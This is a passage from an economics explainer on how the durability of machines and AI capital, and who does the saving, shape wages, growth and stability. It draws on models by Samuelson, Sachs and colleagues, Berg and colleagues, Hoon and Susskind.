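The expressions agree when δ is 1. Once enough robots are available, the user cost is a ceiling on the wage, because no employer will pay a person more than that for the same work. With r = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, the ceiling is 1.05c for the one-period robot and 0.25c for the lasting one. A worker who earns 100 loaves a year therefore loses the job to a one-period robot if it costs less than about 95 loaves, and to a lasting robot if it costs less than 400.

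A lasting robot sets a lower ceiling, but that ceiling depends more on the interest rate. If r rises from 5 to 10 per cent, the user cost of the one-period robot rises by about 5 per cent and that of the lasting robot by 20 per cent.

Hoon (2019) derives the second formula in *Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots alongside Conventional Machines*, using a one-sector economy where firms can turn any machine into a robot and back. One robot costs one unit of output, so the wage is r + δ. When these robots become profitable, the wage drops at once and stays at the lower level, although capital and consumption keep growing. The interest rate jumps to a permanently higher level, which keeps the ceiling from falling further.

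### Samuelson's robot

The one-period robot comes from Paul Samuelson's *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (1988). Hoon quotes Samuelson's description of a robot that "lasts one period and can do exactly the work of one man". Samuelson used it to defend David Ricardo's 1821 argument that machinery could lower both wages and total output. Knut Wicksell had accepted that wages could fall, but not that output could. He reasoned that competition leads to Pareto optimality, where nobody can gain without someone else losing, so an invention worth adopting could not make total output fall.

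A small corn economy shows how output can fall. Suppose N workers or robots on a fixed area of land harvest 20√N bushels a year, and each person needs a wage of 1 bushel to subsist. As in Ricardo's theory, population grows if the wage is above subsistence and shrinks if it is below. Without robots, the economy settles at 100 workers, who earn half the harvest, while landlords receive the other half. Now suppose a robot that lasts one period costs 0.9 bushels. At 5 per cent interest, its user cost is 0.945 bushels, just below a worker's wage of 1 bushel.

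| | Before robots | With robots, same population | With robots, after population adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Robots | 0 | 12 | 112 |
| Harvest | 200 | 211.6 | 211.6 |
| Corn used up in making robots | 0 | 10.8 | 100.8 |
| Wages | 100 | 94.5 | 0 |
| Rent and interest | 100 | 106.4 | 110.9 |
| Total income | 200 | 200.9 | 110.9 |

As long as the population stays the same, Wicksell is right. Wages fall by 5.5 per cent, but total income rises slightly. But the robots hold the wage below subsistence, and in Ricardo's theory the population then declines to zero. By then, rent and interest, which Ricardo called the net product, have risen. Total income has fallen by almost half, because the corn that once fed workers now goes into robots and counts as a cost. Samuelson also finds a larger net product and a smaller gross product, which includes wages.

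Income falls only if the robot is just moderately cheaper than a worker. In the corn economy, this means that a one-period robot must have a user cost above about 0.52 bushels. If the 0.9-bushel robot were durable, with a δ of 0.2, its user cost would be 0.225 bushels. Wages would then fall further than with the one-period robot, by 78 per cent before the population changed, but total income would rise to 533 bushels even after the last worker had gone.

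The fall in wages is the part of the argument that still applies to modern economies, because wages no longer determine population in the way Ricardo described.

### Do lasting machines harm workers more?

Ricardo himself blamed the conversion of circulating capital into fixed capital. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, reconstruct his example of a capitalist with £20,000, made up of £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to pay workers. The workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000 a year, leaving a profit of £2,000. One year, half of them build a machine instead. At the end of the year the capitalist has a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of necessaries. After spending the usual £2,000 profit, the capitalist has £5,500 left to pay workers, so employment falls by more than half.

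Freni and Salvadori show that the example is consistent, but only under assumptions that Ricardo did not state. It is consistent, for instance, if the machine suits a particular quality of land and the worst land in use, which determines the profit rate, is the same before and after the machine is introduced. The owners of the better land then receive the gain.

Samuelson (1994), in *La Falacia Clásica Clásica*, the Spanish translation of his article, denies that capital harms workers because it is durable. He uses the name "classical classical fallacy" for the belief that fixed capital harms workers and circulating capital helps them. In his counterexample, there are four successive techniques for growing corn on 100 units of land, the wage is at a subsistence level of 1, and there is no interest. Landlords adopt each new technique because it yields a higher rent than the last.

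| | Technique A | Technique B | Technique C | Technique D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of capital | circulating | fixed | circulating | fixed |
| δ | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Workers employed | 100 | 50 | 33 | 200 |
| Rent | 100 | 200 | 217 | 333 |
| Total income | 200 | 250 | 250 | 533 |

The change from A to B is Ricardo's case, where a machine replaces seed corn and halves employment. From B to C, circulating capital replaces the machine and employment falls again. Technique D brings back a machine and employs six times as many people as C. The labour each technique needs per unit of land determines employment, and a switch to either kind of capital can raise or lower it.

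Hamouda, in *Neoclassical classical fallacy*, objects that this treatment is much more general than Ricardo or the economist John Hicks intended. That may clear Ricardo of a mistake, but it doesn't make the belief correct. Hicks had described a new machine that takes more labour to build and less to operate. Samuelson replies that wages would probably rise at first, as firms drew workers from the fields to build the machines, and might fall only later.

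Other features of an economy matter more to workers than durability does. The economics blog Digitopoly recounts a 1965 model by Herbert Simon, in which labour and capital produce a single good and capital costs 1 + r per unit, as circulating capital does. If making one unit of the good takes *a* units of labour and *b* of capital, then

wa + (1 + r)b = 1

Simon concluded that if the interest rate r stays constant, any technique that firms choose to adopt must raise the wage, because the cost saving has to go to someone and labour is the only scarce factor. Replacing 1 + r with r + δ does not change this conclusion. The conclusion fails in the corn economy because land is also scarce, and landowners receive the gain. Hoon's model has no land, but the interest rate rises, which is the one exception Simon allowed.

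### Two kinds of capital in one price

Lyu (2025), in *Fixed Capital, the Cost Criterion, and the Falling Rate of Profit*, writes prices in a form that covers both kinds of capital:

price = (1 + r) × (materials + wages) + (r + δ) × machines

Spending on materials and wages is multiplied by 1 + r because the firm pays for them at the start of the period and has to recover the whole outlay plus a profit. A machine still exists at the end of the period, so its buyer has to recover only the wear and the profit.

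Lyu uses this equation to re-examine a theorem that Nobuo Okishio published in 1961 and that is an objection to Marx's claim that mechanisation tends to lower profits. According to the theorem, if the real wage stays constant and firms adopt only techniques that lower their costs, the economy's general profit rate cannot fall. Lyu argues that with fixed capital the result depends on what firms count as a cost. If they count materials, wages and wear but leave out the profit that the money tied up in machines could have earned, they may adopt techniques that lower the general profit rate.

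In Lyu's numerical case, machines lose 8 per cent of their value a year and the profit rate starts at 38.72 per cent. A new technique saves 35 per cent of the labour in one consumption sector. The general profit rate rises only if the technique needs less than 4.47 times as many machines as before, but the firm's costs, as Lyu defines them, fall as long as the technique needs less than 15.61 times as many. If it needs 8 times as many, firms adopt it and the profit rate falls to 29.96 per cent.

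When δ is 1, machines last only one period and the two limits are equal. The factor 1 + r then applies to both machines and wages, so leaving it out does not change which technique looks cheaper. When machines last longer, leaving it out does affect the comparison, because a wage ties up money for one period and a machine ties it up for many.

Lyu's result is only as plausible as this way of counting costs. Lyu finds support for it in Marx and in accounting standards, which treat depreciation as a production cost and usually exclude interest. But an investor who can earn 38.72 per cent elsewhere has a good reason to reject a machine that earns less, whatever the accounts show. Earlier extensions of Okishio's theorem to fixed capital counted the profit forgone elsewhere as a cost, and the profit rate does not fall in those models.

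### Technologies 1 and 2 with one-period machines

Durability also changes the behaviour of the two fixed-recipe economies with 100 workers, where the rule was to use all workers and machines whenever possible. If machines last one year, next year's stock is simply this year's output:

K(t+1) = (K − 100)/0.6 (technology 1, capital-intensive machine-building)

K(t+1) = (400 − K)/0.6 (technology 2, capital-intensive baking)

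Under technology 1, the stock that exactly replaces itself is 1.06 machines per worker when machines last and 2.5 when they are used up in a year, so an economy needs far more capital to avoid collapse in the second case. Starting with 110 machines leads to runaway machine-building if machines last. If they are used up, the economy builds 17 in the first year and has only those in the second. It uses all 17 for baking, so in the third year it has no machines and no bread.

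Even at the balance of 250 machines, four fifths of them have to make replacements, and the economy bakes only 50 loaves a year instead of 98.

The table shows what happens when each economy starts ten machines away from balance.

| Year | Technology 1, from 240 machines | Technology 1, from 260 machines | Technology 2, from 260 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 260 | 260 |
| 1 | 233 | 267 | 233 |
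| 2 | 222 | 278 | 278 |
| 3 | 204 | 296 | 204 |
| 4 | 173 | 327 | 327 |
| 5 | 121 | 379 | 121 |
| 6 | 36 | 464 | 464 |
| 7 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Technology 1 still drives the economy away from balance. The gap grows more slowly, by a factor of 1.67 a year compared with 2.57 when machines lasted, because an extra machine no longer lasts to add to the next year's surplus. The limit that labour places on the number of machines also falls, from 5,000 to 500.

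Technology 2 changes more. Its swings died out when machines lasted, but now each swing is 1.67 times as large as the one before and in the opposite direction. In year 6 the economy has so many machines that everyone bakes and nobody builds, which leaves no machines for year 7. For a general δ, each swing is the previous one multiplied by 1 − δ − 1.67, so the swings die out if and only if δ is below one third, which means that machines last more than three years on average. A capital-intensive consumption sector therefore does not guarantee stability when capital is short-lived and production takes a whole period.

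The full-use rule again causes the collapses. A planner with technology 1 and 240 machines could use 200 machines and 50 workers to build 250 new machines, and put the other 40 machines and 40 workers into baking. Ten people would have no work for a year and there would be 40 loaves instead of 53, but the economy would then be in balance. Starting from 260 machines, the planner would leave 10 machines idle. Fujio, Lei and colleagues (2021) find in *The miniature two-sector model of optimal growth* that the best policy for an economy with a capital-intensive investment sector has this form, with either unemployment or idle capital until the economy is in balance.

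### Machines and AI that last one period

With two growing stocks, the effect of durability follows from the input recipes alone. In case 2, where each sector is intensive in the other's product, a machine takes 1 machine and 2 units of AI, and a unit of AI takes 3 machines and 1 unit of AI. For some mixes of output, the stocks needed are simply λ times the outputs. Such a λ has to satisfy

(1 − λ)² = 6

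which gives λ₁ = 3.45 and λ₂ = −1.45. The positive eigenvalue belongs to the balanced mix and the negative one to an imbalance between machines and AI.

If output needs stocks λ times as large, the stocks produce 1/λ of themselves in a period. Including what survives, the balanced part of the economy multiplies by 1 − δ + 1/λ₁ and the imbalance by 1 − δ − 1/|λ₂|. The economy returns to balance if the imbalance grows more slowly than the balanced part, whatever its sign:

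−(1 − δ + 1/λ₁) < 1 − δ − 1/|λ₂| < 1 − δ + 1/λ₁

The right-hand inequality always holds. Rearranging the left-hand one gives

1/|λ₂| − 1/λ₁ < 2(1 − δ)

In case 2 the left side is 0.69 − 0.29 = 0.40, so the economy returns to balance as long as δ is below 0.8. When δ is 1, no recipes of this kind can meet the condition, because the right side is zero and the left side is always positive (λ₁ is the larger eigenvalue).

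With a δ of 1, the original case 2 economy would also shrink by 71 per cent a year. If each sector instead needed only a quarter as much of each input, balanced growth would be 16 per cent a year. In that case, an economy that started with 100 machines and 85 units of AI would have 4 per cent more AI than balanced growth requires. Its ratio of AI to machines would go from 0.85 to 0.74, 1.03, 0.47 and then 3.78, by which time it could no longer use all its AI.

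In case 1, the imbalance grows by a factor of 2.6 a year relative to the economy, compared with 1.38 with lasting capital. So at a δ of 1 the stocks drift apart whichever way the sectors are ranked. The ranking now determines only whether a surplus of AI stays a surplus, as in case 1, or turns into a shortage the next year, as in case 2.

Prices, however, now return to balance in both cases. AI that lasts one period has no resale value, so buyers care only about what it earns in production, and the expected price rises that drove the error in case 2 no longer matter. If the price of AI starts 2 per cent too high, it is less than 1 per cent too low a year later.

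### Cycles that people would choose

In *Competitive Equilibrium Cycles*, Benhabib and Nishimura (1985) showed that capital can rise and fall forever in a competitive economy, even if everybody predicts prices correctly and there are no outside shocks. In a two-sector economy with one kind of capital, these cycles can occur only if the consumption sector is the more capital-intensive one.

The reason is easiest to see if people do not mind uneven consumption. Let a_C and a_I again be labour's shares of cost in the two sectors. Near the steady state, at constant prices, one extra machine today changes next period's stock by

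x = 1 − δ − (ρ + δ) a_C/(a_I − a_C)

Over the same period, a small error in the price of machines is multiplied by (1 + ρ)/x. The economy can settle if either of these effects dies out, because people with foresight will choose the path on which it does. Neither dies out if the size of x is between 1 and 1 + ρ, and the economy can then keep alternating between high and low capital stocks.

When the investment sector is capital-intensive, a_C is larger than a_I and x is always above 1 + ρ, so the price effect dies out and there is no cycle. When the consumption sector is capital-intensive, x can be negative and of the right size for a cycle. A large capital stock then makes bread cheap, so people eat a lot and build few machines. This leaves a small stock, which makes it a good time to build again.

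Impatience widens the range of labour shares in which cycles can occur. Suppose ρ is 50 per cent a period and labour's share in baking is 30 per cent. With one-period capital, x falls in the critical range if labour's share in machine-building is between 60 and 75 per cent. With a δ of 0.1, the range is only 37.5 to 39.5 per cent. If ρ is 2 per cent, the range with one-period capital shrinks to between 60 and 60.6 per cent.

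Impatience of 50 per cent is absurdly high over one year, but spread over a decade it amounts to about 4 per cent a year. Such cycles are therefore more plausible for capital that takes many years to pay off and then has to be replaced all at once. People's dislike of uneven consumption makes them less likely. *Business cycles fluctuations in three-sector intertemporal equilibrium models* (Nishimura, Pelgrin and Venditti, 2025) still finds persistent cycles in a richer model, where they can come from differences in capital intensity, people's choices about when to consume two goods, or both.

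### Electricity, chips and trained models

AI production uses some inputs that last much longer than others. Electricity is circulating capital in the strictest sense, used up so quickly that interest hardly matters. The power stations that generate it are fixed capital and expensive to expand, so utilities are the slowest-growing essential sector in *The AI industrial explosion part 2*. They take 4.3 years to double if firms use capital as they do now, even though the model puts as much output as possible into investment.

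Rented computing is circulating capital for the company that rents it, since each hour of computing is used up when the hour ends. The owner of the hardware holds fixed capital in the form of chips and buildings, and the rent has to cover r + δ on both as well as electricity. Two AI companies with identical operations can therefore appear to use different kinds of capital if one owns its chips and the other rents. For the growth of the whole economy, only the chips and buildings count as lasting stock, whoever owns them. A building can outlast several generations of chips, so it has a lower δ.

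A trained model falls between the two kinds. Training uses up electricity and computing time once and leaves behind something that can work for many periods. Running a model does not wear it out, but its value drops when a better one appears. If the price of equivalent AI falls by a fraction g over the period, the user cost becomes

c[(1 + r) − (1 − δ)(1 − g)]

With r = 0.05, a model that never wears out but loses half its value in a year has a user cost of 0.55c. If a better model makes it worthless within the year, its user cost rises to 1.05c, the same as for Samuelson's robot.

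However, the value a model loses when newer models appear does not count as wear for self-replication. An outdated model can still do the work it did before, and no better model would appear if technology stayed constant, as sustained accumulation assumes. A company that replaces its model every year thus bears the costs of circulating capital, although the economy could keep the old model running as long as it had chips and electricity.

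## Whose saving pays for the machines

Even capital that meets the self-replication condition grows only if somebody saves to pay for it. The models so far mostly assume that somebody will. Uzawa's owners save all their profits, for example, and Rebelo's savers are patient enough. But if most saving comes from workers saving for retirement, automation can reduce the income that pays for new machines. Factor intensity then matters again, because it affects wages.

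### When only the young save

Economists study retirement saving with overlapping-generations models. In the simplest kind, people live for two periods. They work and save when young, then live off their capital when old and leave nothing behind. The young therefore have to buy the whole of the next period's capital stock. If they save a fraction s of their wages,

pK(t+1) = swL

so capital per worker in the next period is s × w/p. The ratio w/p is the number of machines that a wage can buy. Oded Galor gave the two-sector version its general form in 1992, in *A Two-Sector Overlapping-Generations Model*, where savers also predict future prices correctly.

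In the bakery economy's original recipes, machine-building is labour-intensive, and a 10 per cent fall in the price of machines lowers the wage by 20 per cent. A wage then buys 11 per cent fewer machines, even at the lower price. If the two sectors swap recipes, so that machine-building is capital-intensive, the same fall in price raises the wage by 10 per cent, and a wage buys 22 per cent more machines. If the machines are AI systems, cheaper AI therefore reduces investment when the AI-producing sector is labour-intensive and increases it when that sector is capital-intensive.

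This applies when the price falls because of, for instance, cheap imports, while the recipes stay the same. If AI producers instead need 10 per cent less of both inputs, the price of AI can fall by 10 per cent without any change in wages or rentals. A wage then buys 11 per cent more AI under either ranking.

Factor intensity also affects how strongly saving responds as capital accumulates. If both sectors are Cobb-Douglas and capital lasts one period, Galor's set-up implies that K(t+1) is proportional to K(t) raised to the power 1 − a_I, where a_I is labour's share of costs in the investment sector. Capital can therefore grow without limit only if a_I is zero. Doubling the capital stock raises the next generation's stock by 26 per cent if a_I is two thirds and by 87 per cent if it is a tenth.

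### Better robots, less investment

Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, use an overlapping-generations model to show how automation can reduce the saving that pays for it. In the one-good version, traditional firms combine workers with machines, while other firms produce the same good with robots alone. Machines and robots both last one generation, and each robot produces A units of the good in that time.

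Savers hold machines only if these earn as much as robots. When A rises, savers therefore move capital from machines into robots until machines are scarce enough to earn the higher return. Workers are left with fewer machines each, and their wage falls in proportion to

A^(−α/(1−α))

where α is the machines' share of income in traditional firms. Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda (2018), in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, point out that the wage does not depend on the size of the capital stock. Any extra saving goes into robots, so it cannot bring the wage back up.

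In the 2015 paper's first simulation, the young save 30 per cent of their wages, α is 0.33, and A rises from 1.25 to 2. The model's equations then give these figures per worker:

| | Before | First generation with better robots | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| Wage | 0.348 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| Output | 0.478 | 0.484 | 0.441 |

Output rises by about 1 per cent at first, because the economy still has the capital that workers saved when wages were higher. It then falls to 8 per cent below its starting level. The only generation to gain is the one that worked before the improvement and retired after it, and its gain is worth about 15 per cent of lifetime consumption. Later generations earn more on their savings but have lower wages, and they lose about 9 per cent. In general, better robots harm later generations if α/(1 − α) exceeds the fraction of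 wages saved. Here α/(1 − α) is 0.49 and the fraction saved is 0.30.

A transfer from old to young can reverse the result. If the government taxes retirees' capital income at about 70 per cent and pays the proceeds to the young, the transfer offsets the whole fall in wages. Saving and capital then stay at their old levels. After the tax, retirees get back 1.31 for every unit they saved, up from 1.25 before, so every generation gains.

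Emanuel Gasteiger and Klaus Prettner reach a similar conclusion in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax* (2022), where robots are perfect substitutes for workers in all production. Suppose output is 5K^(1/3)(L + M)^(2/3), where K is the number of machines, L the number of workers and M the number of robots, and the young save 40 per cent of their wages. Without robots, the economy settles at 1.54 machines per worker and a wage of 3.85. If people can build a robot for the price of a machine, the wage falls to 2.65 and stays there, because it must equal the return on a robot. This holds saving at 1.06 units of capital per worker, and growth stops.

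The same technology could support endless growth. If people saved 40 per cent of all income, rather than saving only from wages, capital would eventually grow by about 6 per cent a generation.

### How a second good can restore growth

Sachs and colleagues find that an economy can escape stagnation when people also buy something that robots cannot make, such as personal services. Suppose robots make all of the other good, which can be consumed or turned into capital. The investment sector then uses no labour, so a_I is zero. As the number of robots grows, retirees have more to spend and bid up the price of services. Service workers then earn more and save more, which pays for more robots.

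With half of consumer spending going on services and the other parameters as before, capital changes by

K(t+1) = 0.131 × A × K(t)

Growth therefore requires A above 7.6, a return of about 7 per cent a year if a generation lasts 30 years. The technology alone permits growth at any A above 1. The two thresholds differ because of who saves. The table applies the same 30 per cent saving rate to different kinds of income, including the part of capital income needed to replace worn-out robots.

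| Income that people save from | Lowest A for endless growth |
|---|---|
| Wages only | 7.6 |
| Capital income only | 3.3 |
| Both | 2.6 |

If A is below the threshold, capital shrinks until it is worth hiring workers again to make the automatable good. Wages then recover, people save more, and production may switch back to robots. In a second simulation by Sachs and colleagues, where robots improve every five periods, the first two improvements make later generations worse off and the third starts this kind of cycle. The fourth pushes A above the threshold, and wages, capital and output then grow without limit.

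The capital intensity of services affects how much harm the early improvements do. As long as workers and robots both make the automatable good, better robots also draw machines away from services. If services depend heavily on machines, they become more expensive relative to other goods. With the parameters above, later generations escape harm only if machines account for less than about 7 per cent of the cost of services.

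### Code that outlasts its authors

In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2017) apply the same logic to software. "High-tech" workers write code or provide services, while "low-tech" workers provide only services. Goods production combines code with physical capital and uses no labour directly. Writing code requires only labour, so the sector that produces it is as labour-intensive as possible.

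The simulated innovation makes code last longer. The depreciation rate of code falls from 1 to 0.3, so 70 per cent of it survives into the next generation instead of none. Coders' pay rises immediately because they can now sell the future use of their code. But as old code accumulates, firms need less new code, and many coders move into services.

The table shows the effects when the two types of workers are perfect substitutes in services. All figures are changes from the starting level.

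| | Young save 20% of income | Young save 95% of income |
|---|---|---|
| National income, at its peak | +16% | +41% |
| National income, long run | −13% | +18% |
| Wage, long run | −32% | −1% |
| Physical capital, long run | about −65% | −35% |

Physical capital falls because lower wages leave the young with less to save and because they spend part of their savings on old code. Buying that code transfers it from one generation to the next without adding any machines. A very high saving rate prevents the fall in national income, but no working population saves close to 95 per cent of its income.

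Coders' wages can rise if coders become more productive. In a run where people save half their income and half of all code survives, coders' wages end up 10 per cent below their starting level. If each coder also writes 50 per cent more code, wages end up 10 per cent above it. Longer-lasting code and higher productivity both make code more plentiful, but longer-lasting code makes past coders' work compete with that of present coders, while higher productivity raises the value of present coders' work.

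Making all code free does not solve the problem. In a version of the model where every firm can use old code without paying, coders lose the income from the future use of what they write. National income peaks at 5 per cent above its starting level but ends up 8 per cent below it.

### When owners do the saving

Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, object that models like these leave all saving to wage earners, although most regular wage earners in the United States have little left to save. In their own model, workers spend everything they earn, and capitalists who plan over an unlimited horizon do all the investing.

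Lower wages then no longer reduce saving. Better robots raise profits, and capitalists respond by investing in both robots and traditional capital. Traditional capital makes human labour more productive, so wages eventually recover. In the long run, investment brings the rental rate of both kinds of capital back to ρ + δ, and the cost reduction from better robots has to go to workers, as in Simon's argument.

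In one simulation, robot productivity triples and the elasticity of substitution between robots and people is 2.5. Output eventually rises by 71 per cent and the wage by 24 per cent. If the stock of traditional capital stayed constant, output would rise by only 21 per cent and the wage would fall by 11 per cent. So the owners' extra investment in traditional capital accounts for most of the growth and all of the long-run wage gain.

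That gain takes a long time to arrive. The wage stays below its starting level for about twenty years in this simulation, partly because owners at first cut investment in traditional capital to pay for robots. In a variant with an elasticity of 10, the wage stays below that level for 142 years. If robots are perfect substitutes for people, wages never recover, even though capital grows for ever. In one such run, wages end up 13 per cent lower.

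Berg and colleagues also test whether a sector that robots cannot enter protects workers. In this variant, robots replace only low-skilled workers, and skilled workers save as capitalists do. The relevant factor intensity is each sector's ratio of low-skilled to skilled labour, rather than of capital to labour. If the protected sector employs relatively many low-skilled workers, they should gain from higher demand for its output. But such a sector can also expand easily by hiring the low-skilled workers whom robots displace, which limits the rise in the price of its output.

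The simulations give the protected sector either 1.6 or 0.44 low-skilled workers per skilled worker, compared with about one in the rest of the economy. In both cases, low-skilled workers do worse for a long time than they would without a protected sector. A few parameter combinations raise all wages, but only by a few per cent and only if robots improve little.

### Can saving fall fast enough to stop growth?

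Trammell and Korinek accept that automation may move income towards people who save less. They argue that this still cannot stop growth from accelerating if machines keep getting better at making machines. They leave out depreciation, so the consumption of an investor with a constant η (dislike of uneven consumption) grows at the rate

(A − ρ)/η

With ρ = 0.02 and η = 2, the investor's consumption grows by 5 per cent a year when A is 0.12, by 11 per cent when A is 0.24 and by 23 per cent when A is 0.48. The fraction of income saved may fall as returns rise, but not so far that growth stops accelerating, because output has to keep up with consumption. The exception is an investor whose η rises without limit, and fast enough, as consumption grows.

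This argument concerns one investor who lives from today into the distant future. If people instead live for two periods and leave nothing to their children, the formula links consumption only within each life, so a generation need not start out richer than the one before it.

In the one-good economy of Sachs and colleagues, each doubling of A raises retirees' consumption by 42 per cent but lowers wages and capital by 29 per cent. If A rose by 2 per cent a year for ever, output would eventually grow by only about 1 per cent a year, without accelerating. Trammell and Korinek's conclusion therefore holds only if investors live very long or families pass on their wealth. It also concerns improving technology. If A is constant, the outcome again depends on whether A exceeds δ + ρ.

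### Breakaway

Real economies have savers of both kinds. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* therefore assigns separate saving rates to wages, income from machines and income from AI labour. "Breakaway" occurs when the second and third sources can finance automation without any saving from wages:

s_K × income from machines + s_M × income from AI labour ≥ required investment

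The required investment replaces worn-out machines and AI, maintains the technology that makes workers more productive, and automates further tasks at a given pace. Breakaway can happen while people still do many tasks, and an almost fully automated economy may still depend on workers' savings.

Breakaway can also persist while automation reduces output, because automation moves income from workers to the owners of AI. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 64 units of AI labour, with an elasticity of substitution of 2 between them. Machines account for a third of income, and owners save 30 per cent of their income from machines and AI. Automation rises from 50 to 60 per cent of tasks while the stocks of machines and AI stay fixed. The required investment in the last row is an assumption.

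| | 50% of tasks automated | 60% of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 97.0 |
| Wages | 37.0 | 29.4 |
| Income from machines | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| Income from AI labour | 29.6 | 35.3 |
| Saving from machine and AI income | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| Required investment | 18.5 | 19.5 |

Output falls by 3 per cent because the extra automation relies more on AI, which is scarcer than human labour. Wages fall by a fifth, but owners receive more in total and save more, so their surplus over the required investment rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

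A competitive firm would have no reason to automate in this way, because doing so would raise its costs at the original wages and rentals. The model takes the required pace of automation as given, so it shows that owners could finance this step but not that they would choose it.

A larger stock of AI labour always increases saving from machine and AI income, though the extra saving may not cover the cost of maintaining the stock. The effect on wages depends on how easily AI replaces people. If machines earn a third of income, more AI raises wages when the elasticity of substitution between AI and people is below 3 and lowers them when it is above 3. So AI accumulation can raise workers' wages even as it makes their savings unnecessary.

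The breakaway condition also helps compare the earlier models. In the model of Sachs and colleagues, retirees consume all their capital income, so s_K and s_M are both zero and breakaway is impossible however productive robots become. In the main model of Berg and colleagues, workers save nothing, so owners already finance all investment.

### How much do owners reinvest?

The disagreement comes mainly from the assumed link between saving and the source of income. Adding bequests to the one-good economy of Sachs and colleagues shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose retirees leave part of their gross capital income to their children, who keep all of it invested, and robots improve as before, with A rising from 1.25 to 2.

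| Share of gross capital income left to heirs | Long-run change in capital |
|---|---|
| 0% | −21% |
| 10% | −13% |
| 20% | −1% |
| 30% | +24% |
| 50% or more | growth without limit |

When A is 2, retirees who leave half of their gross capital income to their heirs pass on their original capital intact. Endless growth therefore only requires retirees to live off the interest, because each new generation adds its own savings to what it inherits. Leaving about a fifth of gross capital income is enough to keep capital from falling.

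Benzell and colleagues recognise that their result depends on generations being selfish. If parents cared about their descendants, they would use gifts and bequests to spread the gains from longer-lasting code. Benzell and colleagues defend this assumption by citing studies of families that find little evidence of such altruism. But the calculation above does not depend on why people leave wealth behind. Capital also stays invested if its owners die before spending it, or if companies reinvest their profits.

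Who owns the capital affects growth only through how much of the capital income the owners reinvest. If workers owned all the robots through pension funds and spent the proceeds in retirement, they would behave like the retirees in Sachs and colleagues' model. If they owned the robots through a permanent fund that paid out only part of its returns, capital could grow as it does with the capitalists in Berg and colleagues' model, and workers would share in the income even if their wages fell.

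## Where workers and countries specialise

People who own no capital depend on their wages, and wages depend on which jobs people still do as machines and AI accumulate. Suppose a unit of AI labour rents for r_M and does ν times the work of one person in a given sector. One person's work there then costs r_M/ν when AI does it, so employers hire people there only if the wage is at most r_M/ν.

If ν is 1 in the AI-producing sector and a quarter in the consumption sector, workers leave the AI-producing sector as soon as the wage exceeds r_M, but they remain cheaper than AI in the consumption sector until the wage reaches 4r_M. Between those two wages, everyone works in the consumption sector.

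Even if AI is better at everything, people can keep their jobs in baking if that is where AI's advantage over them is smallest. For example, if AI did 10 times as much work as a person in AI production and 2.5 times as much in baking, people would work in baking, at a wage between 0.1 and 0.4 of r_M. If AI's advantage were smallest in AI production, people would leave baking first.

### Robots that replace workers and robots that help them

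Workers in Hoon's one-sector economy have no second sector to move to. Their wage falls permanently when firms start converting machines into robots that, like Samuelson's, do exactly the same work as a person. With these robots, which Hoon calls additive, total labour is H + R, where H is the number of people and R the number of robots.

Suppose competition is perfect, machines earn a third of income, δ is 0.1, ρ is 0.02 and η is 1. The economy starts with 70 machines per 100 workers. When robots arrive, firms convert 13 of the machines, which leaves 57 machines for 113 workers and robots. If both kinds of capital then earn 15 per cent a year before wear, the wage falls by 11 per cent. From then on, owners add one machine for every two robots, so neither the ratio of machines to total labour nor the wage ever rises.

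After fifty years, wealth has grown to 19 times its starting level and output to almost nine times, while labour's share of income has fallen from 67 to 7 per cent. Consumption drops by about 60 per cent at first because the higher return makes people save more, and it takes thirty years to recover.

Workers do much better if robots multiply their labour. Total labour is then (1 + R)H, and each worker's wage is 1 + R times a constant. The wage may fall at first, because firms again convert some machines, but it then grows with the number of robots even if technology does not change. Labour's share of income stays constant.

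This result depends on robots being able to help everyone at once. In Hoon's formula, one more robot raises the output of every worker, and a new worker benefits from all the existing robots. Hoon's example of software that searches medical databases comes close to this, but another example, a robot that helps older workers carry heavy objects, can help only one person at a time. If H workers had to share R robots, each would have R/H of them, and total labour would be (1 + R/H)H, which is H + R. The effect on wages would then be the same as with robots that replace people.

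Hoon also combines the two kinds of robot in a model where additive robots compete with people in routine jobs, multiplicative robots help people in non-routine jobs, and workers cannot switch between the two types of job. Non-routine wages then grow without limit, while routine wages settle at a constant level. Routine wages can end up higher than before if employers can easily substitute one kind of work for the other and robots expand non-routine work more than routine work.

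In a model with only one good, robots cannot change the relative price of capital goods. Hoon summarises a companion model with two sectors, where additive robots work in the capital-goods sector and lower that price. Cheaper capital goods stimulate innovation in the consumption sector, some workers move from production into innovation, and wages eventually rise. This wage gain comes from improving technology and would not occur if capital accumulated while technology stayed constant.

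Hoon describes the evidence on industrial robots as mixed. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found that robots raised both productivity and wages in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages in US local labour markets by 0.25 to 0.5 per cent.

### A shrinking set of tasks

In Susskind's *A Model of Technological Unemployment* (2017), wages fall towards zero. Making any good takes two tasks. Only "traditional" capital can do one, while either people or "advanced" capital, which corresponds to AI labour, can do the other. The tasks that either people or AI can do range from simple to complex, and people's advantage over AI grows with complexity. AI therefore does all of these tasks up to a certain level of complexity, and people do the rest.

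Suppose a person does as much as one unit of AI in the simplest task and ten times as much in the most complex one, with the advantage rising steadily in between. The economy starts with one unit of AI per worker, and the two kinds of task each account for half of all costs. Traditional capital stays constant.

| | Start | Ten times as much AI | AI ten times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI does, of those open to people and AI | 24% | 61% | 61% |
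| Output | 100 | 161 | 161 |
| Wage, in goods | 100 | 83 | 83 |
| Labour's share of income | 38% | 20% | 20% |
| Rental of a unit of AI, in goods | 100 | 41 | 406 |

Increasing the amount of AI has the same effect on workers as improving its quality, but the increase lowers the rental of each unit, so investment eventually stops. Improving quality raises the rental, which attracts more investment and pushes people out of further tasks.

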